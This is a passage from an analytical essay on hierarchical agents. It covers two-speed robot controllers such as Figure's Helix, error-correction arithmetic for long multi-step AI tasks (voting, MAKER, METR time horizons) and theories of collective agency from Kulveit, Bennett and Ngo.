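A slow model could produce 25 movements at a time, which would give the motors 200 commands a second. But the robot would make the last movement in each batch using what it sensed before the first. If a cup slipped during a batch, the robot wouldn't react until the next one. The number of commands per second is therefore a poor measure of how quickly a robot responds.

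### Robots that run at two speeds

Developers' most common answer has been to pair a large, slow network with a small, fast one. Figure's *Helix* (2025) describes such a system for the upper body of a humanoid robot. The slow network, a vision-language model with seven billion weights, runs seven to nine times a second. It takes in camera images, the positions of the robot's wrists and fingers, and a request such as "pick up the desert item". It turns these into a latent vector, a list of numbers that represents what the robot should do.

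The fast part has only 80 million weights. It receives the latest vector along with its own, more recent images, and adjusts the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second, or about 25 times for each new vector. It also estimates how much of the task is complete, which makes it easier to start the next behaviour at the right time. This somewhat resembles Gat's requirement that a controller detect its own failures, although estimating progress isn't the same as detecting failure.

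Figure trained the slow and fast networks together on about 500 hours of remote-controlled movement. When the fast network made an error, the training procedure worked backwards through the vector to adjust the slow one as well, so nobody had to decide what the numbers in the vector should mean. Figure also gave the slow network slightly older images than the fast one, because the slow network's information would be out of date on a real robot too.

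Helix 02 controls the whole body and has a third, even faster level, a network of ten million weights that keeps the robot balanced by adjusting its joints 1,000 times a second. The network learned entirely in simulation from over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement, and Figure says it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

| Design | Fastest level | Slowest level | What passes down | How the levels came about |
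|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsumption robot, 1986 | Avoids obstacles continuously | Looks for a new corridor when idle | A command that replaces the lower level's own | People wrote each one |
| Three-part robots, 1990s | Feedback loops | Planner that may take longer than several behaviours | A choice of behaviour, with settings | People wrote each one |
| Helix, 2025 | 200 times a second | 7 to 9 times a second | A latent vector | Figure trained both together |
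| Helix 02, 2026 | 1,000 times a second | Slow, at a rate Figure doesn't give | A latent vector, then target positions for the joints | The balance level learned in simulation |

Other companies' models from 2025 differ mainly in the signal between the levels. NVIDIA's GR00T N1, like Helix, joins a slow vision-language model to a faster network for movement and trains them together. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, one model plans and sends instructions in ordinary language to another that moves the robot. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 uses a single model for both jobs, which first describes the next subtask in words and then produces the movements.

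People can read a sentence and correct it, and a developer can replace the model on either side of it. A latent vector can carry details that are hard to put into words, such as the exact angle of a handle, and training can shape it to suit the level below. But if the robot does something strange, its owner can't read the vector to find out why. This is the same trade-off between performance and outside control that Sainburg and Weinreb describe for agents made from a model and a runtime.

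### How well the robots perform

In Figure's main demonstration, a robot running Helix 02 unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 actions in the right order without human help. With its hands full, it closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot. This looks like William James's idea of reaching a fixed goal by varying the means, although the robot may have copied these moves from its training data.

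All these numbers come from Figure itself. The company gave no error rates, didn't say how many attempts the robot needed, and described the task in only one kitchen.

Figure has since been more open about failures. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the company's tests of Helix 2.5 in 30 homes where it had collected no data. The robot tidied toys, folded towels and made beds, and a trial counted as a success only if it finished the whole task without anyone intervening. A model first trained on a large dataset of human behaviour succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for an otherwise identical model without that first stage.

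This comparison is well designed, but both models had the same architecture, so it tests the effect of the data. Neither *Helix* nor *Introducing Helix 02* compares its hierarchy with a single network trained on the same examples. The demonstrations show that a system with several levels can do these jobs, but not how much the levels helped.

### A principle of control or a way around slow models?

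Figure says it uses two networks because vision-language models are general but slow, while small movement policies are fast but narrow. This suggests that the split is a workaround for the large model's slowness. If a chip could run that model 200 times a second, one network might do everything.

The original Helix fits this interpretation. Merel and colleagues suggest that levels help partly because each one receives only the information it needs, but Helix's fast network receives the same kinds of images and body positions as the slow one, only more often. Levels can also help a robot explore, as they did in Nachum and colleagues' experiments, but Helix learned by copying human operators, so it didn't have to discover good behaviour by itself.

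There is better reason to think the balance level in Helix 02 is more than a workaround. It receives information about the robot's joints and movement but no images. It also does a different job from the levels above and learned it from different data. Separate networks seemed to help Nachum's robot for a similar reason.

Slowness might be a lasting reason for hierarchy. Bryson describes the psychologist Karl Lashley's 1951 argument that nerve signals are too slow for the feeling of one note to trigger a pianist's next finger movement, so some other process must activate the whole sequence in advance. Brains still have this problem after hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Larger AI models may also remain slower than smaller ones on the same hardware, so a robot that needs both broad knowledge and quick reactions could always benefit from combining a large, slow model with a small,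 fast one.

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by training a single large network and a two-speed system on the same data, then testing both in a simulation that pauses after every change until the model has responded. If the single network did as well as the two-speed system, the split would only save time. If the two-speed system still did better, particularly with little data or in unfamiliar rooms, the levels would be helping in some other way.

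A second test would keep both networks and change only how often the upper one updates its goal. If eight updates a second worked better than 200 even when computing power was not a limit, holding a goal steady would be useful in itself. Helix 2.5 would be a good model to test because it no longer starts from a pretrained vision-language model, and the slowness of such models was Figure's original reason for dividing the work between two networks.

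Switching off the top level while the robot is working would also be a useful test. Brooks's robot would go back to wandering and avoiding obstacles. In Helix, the fast network uses the most recent vector available, so it would probably keep pursuing the old goal, perhaps closing the robot's hand on a cup that was no longer there. Figure's descriptions don't include such a test.

### Brooks on touch and dexterity

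Brooks is now one of the best-known critics of humanoid robots. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect them to replace human manual workers within decades. He has a commercial interest in the question, since his own company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid companies for investment. But he has also built humanoids for many years and sold thousands of them.

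Brooks's main argument is that engineers put data into a suitable form before networks learned from huge numbers of examples to transcribe speech, label images and write text, although people often describe this as learning everything from raw data. For speech, engineers divided sound into bands of frequencies, using methods developed for telephones. For images, they built in the assumption that a cat looks the same wherever it is in the picture. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

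People rely heavily on touch to handle objects. Brooks describes a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches and took about four times as long. A human hand has around 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks therefore doubts that robots can learn dexterity from videos of human hands, which is how Figure and Tesla were planning to teach them.

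The experiment is less decisive than it looks, because the woman had relied on touch all her life and had no time to learn another method. She also did eventually light the match. A robot that had never had a sense of touch might learn to do the task using cameras in its palms.

Figure's later robots partly answer the objection. Helix 02 uses palm cameras and fingertip sensors that detect a weight of three grams. Figure shows it unscrewing a bottle cap, taking a single pill from a box, picking small metal parts out of a pile, and pushing exactly five millilitres from a syringe. These are the kinds of task Brooks had in mind, but Figure gives no success rates for them. By adding fingertip sensors, the company seems to accept that vision alone isn't enough.

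The Helix 2.5 results are quantified, but they are a weaker reply to Brooks. He quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who says that robots trained by demonstration can fold towels because the task needs little force, no sense of touch, and a precision of only one to three centimetres. In Figure's test, a folded towel passed if its corners were within an inch (about 2.5 centimetres) of each other, so even near-perfect scores would be compatible with Brooks's view. Figure's *Project Go-Big* (2025) is also compatible with it, because the robots learned only to navigate cluttered spaces from human video, which doesn't require skilled fingers.

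Brooks also thinks most robots are learning the wrong kind of thing. They learn a policy, which links what the robot senses now to what it should do now. But people handling an object often seem to follow a plan, and use touch to adjust how they carry it out. Someone searching a bag for keys keeps looking for keys while their fingers respond to whatever they touch. Brooks suggests that the plan might be a finite state machine, a program that switches between a limited number of states when certain events occur. The small programs inside his 1986 robot were also finite state machines, although that robot used them to act without detailed plans.

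Brooks and Figure agree more here than they appear to. Helix's slow network supplies a goal, and the fast one adjusts the movements as new sensor data arrives, which is roughly the arrangement Brooks asks for. But the slow network recalculates its vector several times a second, so the vector may specify only the next action. To unload a dishwasher, the robot also has to keep track of which racks it has emptied and what remains. Figure says that Helix 02 does this for minutes at a time, but doesn't explain how.

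## When reliable parts make a reliable whole

Figure's robot performed 61 actions in a row to unload and reload a dishwasher. If each action succeeded 99% of the time and a single failure spoiled the job, the robot would finish only 54% of its attempts. With 100 steps, it would finish about 37%:

P = pⁿ = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Here p is the probability that one step succeeds and n is the number of steps. Large, distant goals usually take many steps, so a system can't pursue them for long unless its parts are extremely reliable or it can deal with their mistakes.

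The formula assumes that failures are independent and that nothing corrects them. If a check catches nine out of ten failures and the system repeats those steps, only about 0.1% of steps fail permanently. The chance of completing all 100 then rises to 90%, even though the parts are no more reliable than before.

### Simon's watchmakers

Herbert Simon illustrated the value of good organisation with a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep interrupting them. Tempus adds the parts one at a time, and if he puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora first makes units of ten parts that hold together, then joins ten of these into a larger unit, and then joins ten larger units into a watch. When Hora is interrupted, he loses only his work on the unit he is assembling.

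Suppose the chance of an interruption is 1% each time a watchmaker adds a part. To complete a unit of n parts, a watchmaker has to add this many parts on average, counting the ones that are lost:

N = (0.99⁻ⁿ − 1) / 0.01

For a unit of ten, N is about 10.6. Each of Hora's watches takes 111 units (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), or about 1,170 additions. For Tempus, n is 1,000 and N is about 2.3 million, so he does about 2,000 times as much work per watch. Simon's rougher calculation gave 4,000.

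Simon used the parable to explain how a long project can survive interruptions and why evolution produces systems with parts inside parts. Dehghani and Levin cite it in support of modular AI. A coding agent that saves a working version of its program after every change has much the same advantage as Hora.

But stable units don't prevent mistakes or reveal them. Suppose the 1% is instead the chance that a part is faulty and stays in place unnoticed. Each watchmaker would then make a perfect watch only about once in 23,000 attempts. Hora's units would help only if someone tested each one before using it. A collapsed watch is also an unusually obvious failure, while a mistake in a program or plan can go unnoticed for a long time.

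Hora's units hold together, but unlike Levin's cells, they don't repair themselves or pursue goals. The parable therefore supports modularity but gives no reason to prefer delegation.

### Voting with unreliable voters

In 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann published *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, which deals with undetected errors. His basic method is a vote in which three copies of a component do the same job and another component passes on the answer that at least two of them gave.

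For a yes-or-no answer, the error rate after the vote is:

e′ = v + (1 − 2v)(3e² − 2e³)

Here e is the error rate of each copy and v is the error rate of the voter, the component that counts the votes. If the copies err 1% of the time and the voter never does, the result is wrong about 0.03% of the time, because two copies have to fail at once. If the voter also errs 1% of the time, the result is wrong 1.03% of the time, slightly worse than using one copy with no vote. If the voter errs 0.1% of the time, the result is wrong about 0.13% of the time.

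The last voter therefore limits how reliable the system can be. Von Neumann avoided relying on a single voter until the very end by replacing each wire in a machine with a bundle of wires that all carry the same signal, and repeating each operation across the bundle. After each operation, a set of voters takes wires from the bundle in random groups of three and produces a fresh bundle.

Suppose 10% of the wires in a large bundle are wrong, and each voter errs 1% of the time. After one round of voting, about 3.7% of the wires are wrong, then 1.4%, then 1.1%. The share never reaches zero because the voters keep introducing new errors, but it stays close to 1% however many operations follow, so the majority of the bundle almost always carries the right signal. With three-way votes, this works as long as each voter errs less than one time in six, though it takes a great many extra components.

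Unreliable parts can make a whole that works reliably over a very long series of operations, as long as something corrects errors at every stage, before they build up. The parts don't need to have goals or adapt.

However, the copies need to fail independently. Suppose each of the three still errs 1% of the time, but one case in 1,000 is so misleading that all three get it wrong. Even with a perfect voter, the error rate after the vote is then about 0.12%, four times the rate if they erred independently. Adding more copies can't bring it below 0.1%. Copies of one language model have the same weights, so many of the same cases may well mislead them all.

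### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested how long a task a language model could complete with the help of voting. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed completely with more.

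The system, MAKER, calls the model for only one move at a time. Each call includes the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, and ordinary software passes both to the next call.

For each move, MAKER keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and its wrong answers all agree, which is the worst case, the probability of getting all s moves right is:

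P = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

The table gives the results of this formula for the 20-disk puzzle.

| Lead required (k) | Model errs on 1 move in 1,000 | Model errs on 1 move in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | Practically 0% | Practically 0% |
| 2 | 35% | Practically 0% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | Almost 100% | 99% |

Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before it answers, and required a lead of three. MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

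At an error rate of one in 1,000, the cost formula implies about 3.2 million votes, or just over three per move. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the total cost rises only slightly faster than the number of moves. Choosing a small model saved thousands of dollars. A more expensive reasoning model would have cost more overall even if it had never made a mistake.

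The cost depends far more on how finely MAKER divides the task. Suppose the model errs on one move in 100 and has to produce 1,000 moves per call. Hardly any of its answers would be entirely correct, so MAKER would have to collect a huge number before enough of them matched. According to the formula, this would cost around 23,000 times as much as voting on single moves. Tempus has the same problem, and voting on each move is like testing each of Hora's units before using it.

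### Why this was a favourable case

GPT-4.1 mini attempted 10,000 random moves in two separate runs, and no move it got wrong in one run was wrong in the other. The full puzzle included some harder moves, though, one of which took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced errors that recurred across runs by discarding any answer that was very long or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, presumably because the model's reasoning had become confused.

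Several features of the puzzle made it suitable. The researchers supplied a correct strategy, so the model never had to work out the steps. The position of the disks contains nearly all the information needed for the next call. Each move has one right answer, so software can count votes by looking for exact matches, and this count is almost never wrong. The disks also stay in place while the votes come in.

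Few real projects are like this. Two good engineers might propose different repairs for the same bug, and a vote by exact match would treat them as disagreeing. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment tests whether a model can execute a plan, not whether it has the insight to make one. They also tried having agents divide up the task themselves and vote on the division. They call the early results on multiplying large numbers promising, but it is an open question whether most important problems can be divided suitably.

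A short computer program can also solve the Tower of Hanoi, so the experiment was meant to test a method. MAKER is extremely reliable but has very little agency, because people set in advance both its goal and how it would reach it.

### Errors that lead to more errors

MAKER starts each call with a fresh context. Many agents instead keep a growing record of their work, including old mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a deliberately simple task to study how this record affects a model. They gave the model a list of five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total.

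If accuracy stayed the same at every step, the number of steps a model could complete with a 50% chance of success would be:

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

At 99% accuracy, H is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point therefore makes a task ten times as long feasible. Progress on short tests can seem to be slowing while the length of task a model can complete is growing quickly.

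But accuracy didn't stay the same. Qwen3-32B, the best of seven models in one experiment, was almost perfect on the first step. Within 15 turns, the chance that it had made no mistakes fell below 50%.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's previous answers in the conversation with correct ones, or with a mixture of correct and incorrect ones, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the previous answers contained, the more the model made. Very large models were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all their previous answers were correct, but earlier errors still made them less accurate.

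Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text will also continue a pattern of mistakes. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* points out that small errors can also lead a system trained only on records of behaviour into situations its training didn't cover, where it makes more errors.

The arithmetic of long tasks assumes that errors at each step are independent. Self-conditioning breaks that assumption and makes models less reliable over long tasks than the arithmetic suggests. But it isn't inevitable, since Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were no less accurate at turn 100 when every previous answer in the record was wrong. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that didn't reason, though asking them to check their own answers only partly solved the problem.

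The researchers also tested how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the ranking matters less than the finding that models that seemed similar on short tests could differ widely on long ones.

Majority voting increased the number of steps only marginally. MAKER succeeded with voting, but it votes after every step. When a model does hundreds of additions before the vote, there may be few correct answers to vote for.

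### Half-lives for AI agents

Real tasks aren't divided into a known number of steps. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures their length by how long a human expert takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR finds it by fitting an S-shaped curve to the agent's results on tasks of many lengths, mostly in software, and uses the same curve to find the 80% horizon.

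The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of a task, as measured in human time. Its chance of success then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance:

S(t) = 0.5^(t/H)

Here t is the length of the task and H is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes a day's work half the time will complete two days' work a quarter of the time. The 80% horizon should always be 0.322 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5).

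For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord was writing, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15. Ord took this rough fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. But METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put models' 80% horizons at between a quarter and a sixth of their 50% horizons, whereas the formula predicts about a third.

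### The puzzle of Claude Opus 4.5

The formula is much less accurate for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added in December 2025. On the original set of tasks, the model's 50% horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, a record at the time, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A constant failure rate would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

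Some of the mismatch may be noise. Only 14 of the 170 tasks in the original set took eight hours or more. METR's range for the 50% horizon extended beyond 20 hours, probably because of limited data, according to The Decoder. But if the rate were constant, an 80% horizon of 27 minutes would imply a 50% horizon of only 84 minutes, so METR's estimate would have to be more than three times too high.

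Another explanation is that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. An agent that has survived the first hour may have understood the problem and be less likely to fail in the second. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate in favour of a more flexible formula:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

The number λ sets the timescale, and k (unrelated to MAKER's lead) controls how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls over time if k is below 1. Ord cites an analysis in which k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 should be about 44 minutes. That is closer to the measured 27 minutes, but matching it would require a k of about 0.48. Ord was puzzled that the estimated k for Opus 4.5 was similar to other models' and thought noise might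 be responsible.

A third explanation is that some tasks are harder for an AI than others that take people just as long. Ord mentioned this in a 2025 footnote. Suppose Opus 4.5 has a constant failure rate during each task, but its half-life is 20 minutes on 30% of tasks and ten hours on the rest. It would then succeed on 80% of 27-minute tasks and 50% of tasks lasting 4 hours and 49 minutes, as METR estimated. The failure rate would appear to fall with length only because nearly all the long tasks it completed were the easier kind.

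In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that this ambiguity is general. If a model's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can always produce METR's curve. For Opus 4.5, the ratio is 9%. The mismatch rules out a single half-life for all tasks, but it doesn't show that the failure rate changes during any particular task.

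### What repeated attempts reveal

Zhao gets around the ambiguity by looking at repeated attempts. If the failure rate is constant within each task, two attempts at a 30-minute task carry the same risk as one attempt at an equally difficult 60-minute task. An agent should therefore succeed twice in a row on a 30-minute task as often as it succeeds once on a 60-minute task, even if some tasks are much harder than others. If the rate falls during a task, the second half of the long task should be safer than a fresh start, so two successes in a row on the short task should be less common than one success on the long task, and if the rate rises, they should be more common.

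Zhao found no clear case of a falling rate in METR's data. For the five strongest models, including Opus 4.5, the results on the original tasks suggested a rising rate. On METR's newer tasks, the results depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The evidence for a rising rate disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

This preprint is by one researcher, who discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and writing. Its conclusions rest on assumptions that the data can't confirm, such as that tasks of different lengths contain the same mix of difficulty. Even a clear result could mean either that errors accumulate during a task or that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time people need. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to test agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task, as Sinha and colleagues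 did with their running totals.

Repeated attempts also show how often copies of a model fail together. METR found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would all have the same outcome on only about 3% of tasks.

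This limits how much running several copies can improve an agent. Suppose GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results. One copy then completes half of all the tasks, and so does a majority vote of three copies. If a reliable test can recognise a successful attempt, three copies complete about 63%. No number of copies can complete more than 67%, because every copy fails on the remaining third. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a greater variety of models and prompts, which could help if the variants fail on different tasks.

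Giving agents different jobs adds its own risk, because they have to pass work to one another. A single agent that is 97% reliable at each stage of a ten-stage project would finish about 74% of projects. Ten specialists that are each 99% reliable would finish 90% if every handover succeeded. If each of the nine handovers succeeded only 97% of the time, they would finish 69%, fewer than the single agent. Modules therefore make a system more reliable only if the links between them are reliable too.

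### How far to trust the horizons

METR (2026) has since expanded its set to 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more. In March 2026 it also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its estimates. It still warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, which makes it hard to tell how much longer a task the strongest models can complete.

The horizons are also shorter than they sound. METR compares agents with skilled people who are new to a project, and an employee who knows the code would often be faster. Most of the tasks are well specified, and software can score them. Real work is usually messier, and agents do worse on messy tasks. Their scores also drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

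METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, although many jobs would require at least that much reliability. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extrapolation can't replace measurement because the result depends too much on the assumed curve. For Opus 4.5, assuming a constant failure rate and using METR's 50% horizon gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while drawing METR's type of curve through both the 50% and 80% estimates gives about seven seconds.

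A task with many steps is also not necessarily a long task. MAKER's success on the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi doesn't show that GPT-4.1 mini can do 12 days of an engineer's work, even though a person making one move per second would need 12 days to finish the puzzle. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. An agent that cleared its record after each step, as MAKER does, would avoid being misled by its old mistakes, but it might also repeat them.

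## When a system of parts acts as one agent

MAKER solved its puzzle, but the goal of solving it came from the researchers who built the system, not from any single call to the model. When a traveller runs for a train, no cell in the traveller's legs has the goal of catching it, but nobody outside the traveller had to supply that goal. Reliable parts can carry out a goal in both cases, so we can't tell from their reliability alone whose goal it is, or when the parts together count as an agent.

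### Agents made of agents

Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, uses the term "hierarchical agency" for agents that contain other agents, as companies contain departments and departments contain people. In Filan's podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, he decides what counts as an agent using the intentional stance, which explains a system's behaviour by its beliefs and goals. "The cat is chasing the mouse" is a short description that predicts a lot, while a physical description of the cat would be extremely long. Hierarchical agency exists where intentional descriptions are useful at two levels at once. For example, it may help to know both that a company wants to expand abroad and that its sales director wants a promotion.

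Game theory describes agents on the same level, such as two companies or two countries. Kulveit thinks no comparable theory exists for the relation between a whole and its parts. He wants a theory that represents wholes and parts as the same kind of mathematical object, so that it also applies to the next level up. It should allow influence in both directions and let each level have goals about the other, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal.

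Existing theories meet only some of these requirements. Social choice theory, which studies voting and similar procedures, turns members' preferences into a collective decision, but that decision is usually something like a contract, not another agent with wishes about its members. Cartesian frames, a mathematical way to separate an agent from its environment, do not represent goals. Kulveit is more positive about models of markets, in which traders and the market influence each other.

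Kulveit's example of a cult shows why he wants both directions. The members may sincerely approve of everything the cult does, so comparing their preferences with the cult's would reveal no conflict. Kulveit still thinks something has gone wrong, because the cult has gained agency by taking it from its members. In a family that works well, belonging makes each member more capable. A group can also fail in the opposite way to the cult, when so much control moves down to the members that the whole becomes weak or falls apart.

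Kulveit argues that an agent containing other agents doesn't necessarily have more power than they do, so we can't assume that the top agent directs the rest and is the only one that matters. A university's tea society, for example, contains students and has some agency, but not much. Even where the whole is powerful, as in a cult, describing only the whole would leave out the harm to its members.

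Kulveit worries that companies and states treat people well partly because they need people to think for them. A company that gradually moved this work to AI could remain the same agent while the people in it lost their bargaining power. He compares this with countries that rely on oil or diamonds for income, which tend to be less democratic. Filan points out that Norway and Australia are exceptions, and Kulveit suggests that the outcome depends on whether a country had good institutions before it got rich from its resources.

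Some critics agree that we need to know when a system of agents counts as one agent, but aren't convinced that hierarchy is the right frame, since the question applies to any group, with or without levels. One test is whether some goal would make the group's behaviour its single best option. Suppose a footballer taking a penalty and the goalkeeper each choose a side at random, because the opponent could exploit a predictable choice. No goal for the pair would make random choices uniquely best. Whether the pair wanted the shot to go in or be saved, someone choosing for both could do at least as well by fixing their sides in advance. By this test, the players have goals individually but not as a pair.

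This test excludes some groups but lets in too many others. Two strangers who always take the same bus would pass it, because some goal would make their joint behaviour the best choice. A more basic doubt is whether the parts of a mind are agents at all. The language models with a shared workspace had specialised parts, but the experiments gave no evidence that any part had a goal of its own.

### A policy that every part can accept

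Bennett, whose Law of the Stack concerns the relation between levels, also gives a condition for parts on the same level to form a collective. Each part has a set of policies that are correct for its own task. The collective's set contains only the policies that all the parts share:

Π(whole) = Π₁ ∩ Π₂ ∩ … ∩ Πₘ

The parts have a collective identity, in Bennett's sense, if this set contains at least one policy.

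Suppose two flatmates share a thermostat. One accepts 18, 19 or 20 degrees and the other accepts 19, 20 or 21, so they can agree on 19 or 20. Then the first has to save money and can accept only 18 or 19, while a doctor tells the second to stay warm, which leaves 20 or 21. Each still has two acceptable settings, but they no longer have one in common.

With more parts, a smaller group may continue without the rest. Suppose three flatmates accept {a, b, c}, {b, c, d} and {c, d, e}, where e is 22 degrees. All three accept c. If the first stops accepting c, no setting suits everyone, but the second and third still both accept c and d. Bennett calls a smaller group like this a "splinter".

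He concludes that designers should put as few restrictions on the parts as the job allows. To see why tolerance matters, suppose there are ten possible policies and each part accepts eight of them at random. Three parts will share about five policies on average (10 × 0.8³), and ten parts will share about one. If each part accepts only three policies, three parts will share 0.27 on average, so they will usually have none in common. Larger collectives therefore need parts that are more tolerant, or some way to bring the parts' preferences together.

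Bennett's condition explains how a collective breaks down better than it identifies one. Two people in different cities might both accept 19 degrees without forming a collective. A shared policy makes joint action possible, but the parts also have to find it and keep to it. The condition also applies to a single moment, whereas families and companies often survive periods when no policy suits every member. Bennett suggests extending the theory to cover conflicts that a higher level resolves over time.

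### Cancer as a loss of coordination

Bennett describes splintering as "cancer-like", but says this is a formal analogy and not a biological claim. In Levin's biological account, a cell that loses electrical contact with its neighbours returns to single-celled goals, such as feeding and dividing, and treats the rest of the body as its environment.

Levin's laboratory has tested this idea in tadpoles. In one set of experiments, researchers gave embryos cancer-causing genes, which produced tumour-like growths. Fewer growths appeared when the researchers also used ion channels to change the cells' voltage, even though the cancer-causing genes were still active. In another set, changing the voltage of certain cells made pigment cells multiply and invade other tissues, although their genes were undamaged.

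The standard explanation of cancer is genetic. Cells accumulate mutations in genes that control growth and repair, and those whose mutations help them multiply outgrow their neighbours. Strong evidence supports this. Some inherited mutations greatly increase a person's risk of cancer, and some drugs work by blocking the protein a particular mutation produces.

The two explanations are partly compatible, because a mutation might do its damage by disrupting a cell's communication. But they suggest different outcomes if doctors restored the signals and left the mutations in place. The tadpole experiments are some evidence that this could help. However, tumour-like growths in tadpoles may be a poor guide to human cancers, and a change in voltage might slow cell division directly without giving the cell any larger goal.

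Bennett's formal model also differs from Levin's account more than their shared vocabulary suggests. In the model, a collective breaks up because restrictions on its parts are too tight, and the remedy is to loosen them. In Levin's account, the cancerous cell receives too few signals from the body, and the remedy is to reconnect it. Similarly, a company might need better communication if its employees ignore one another, but fewer rules if its rules contradict each other.

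### Coalitions and their members

The AI researcher Richard Ngo prefers to call agents made of agents "coalitional" rather than "hierarchical". A hierarchical theory could describe three levels that do three different jobs without explaining anything about a fourth, whereas coalitions tend to have a similar structure at every scale. For example, an alliance contains countries, which contain provinces, and a political coalition contains parties, which contain factions. Kulveit also wants one theory for every level, so he and Ngo disagree mostly about the name.

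If a whole is a coalition, its members may be better or worse off inside it. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) study this mathematically in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent an agent as a set of probabilities for possible outcomes, where a high probability means that the agent both expects and favours an outcome. The agent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives to that outcome. Training a language model to predict text maximises the same score.

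To combine agents, Lee and colleagues multiply their probabilities:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … / Z

Here o is an outcome, the β's are the agents' weights, which add up to 1, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they also add up to 1. This method is called logarithmic pooling. The alternative, linear pooling, takes a weighted average of the agents' probabilities.

Suppose two friends are planning an evening. Both strongly favour a restaurant, but they disagree about the alternatives. With equal weights, the two methods give these results:

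| Outcome | First friend | Second friend | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | 90% | 90% | 90% | 91.8% |
| Cinema | 8% | 2% | 5% | 4.1% |
| Karaoke | 2% | 8% | 5% | 4.1% |

Each friend's average welfare is −0.375 when acting alone, −0.417 under the linear pool and −0.360 under the logarithmic pool. Logarithmic pooling benefits both because their disagreements about the alternatives partly cancel out, which leaves more probability for the outcome they both want.

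A formula from Lee and colleagues shows when an agent gains:

gain = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ)

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and KL measures how far the pool's probabilities differ from the agent's own. KL is never negative, so an agent can gain only if the pool has lower entropy than the agent's own probabilities. For every member to gain, the pool must have lower entropy than any member's probabilities.

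This explains two of the impossibility results. A linear pool is at least as undecided as its members on average, so it can't be more decided than the most decided member. Logarithmic pooling also fails when there are only two outcomes. If one agent gives an outcome 80% and another gives it 60%, the pool must fall between them, so the second agent gains but the first loses. With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain, as the two friends do.

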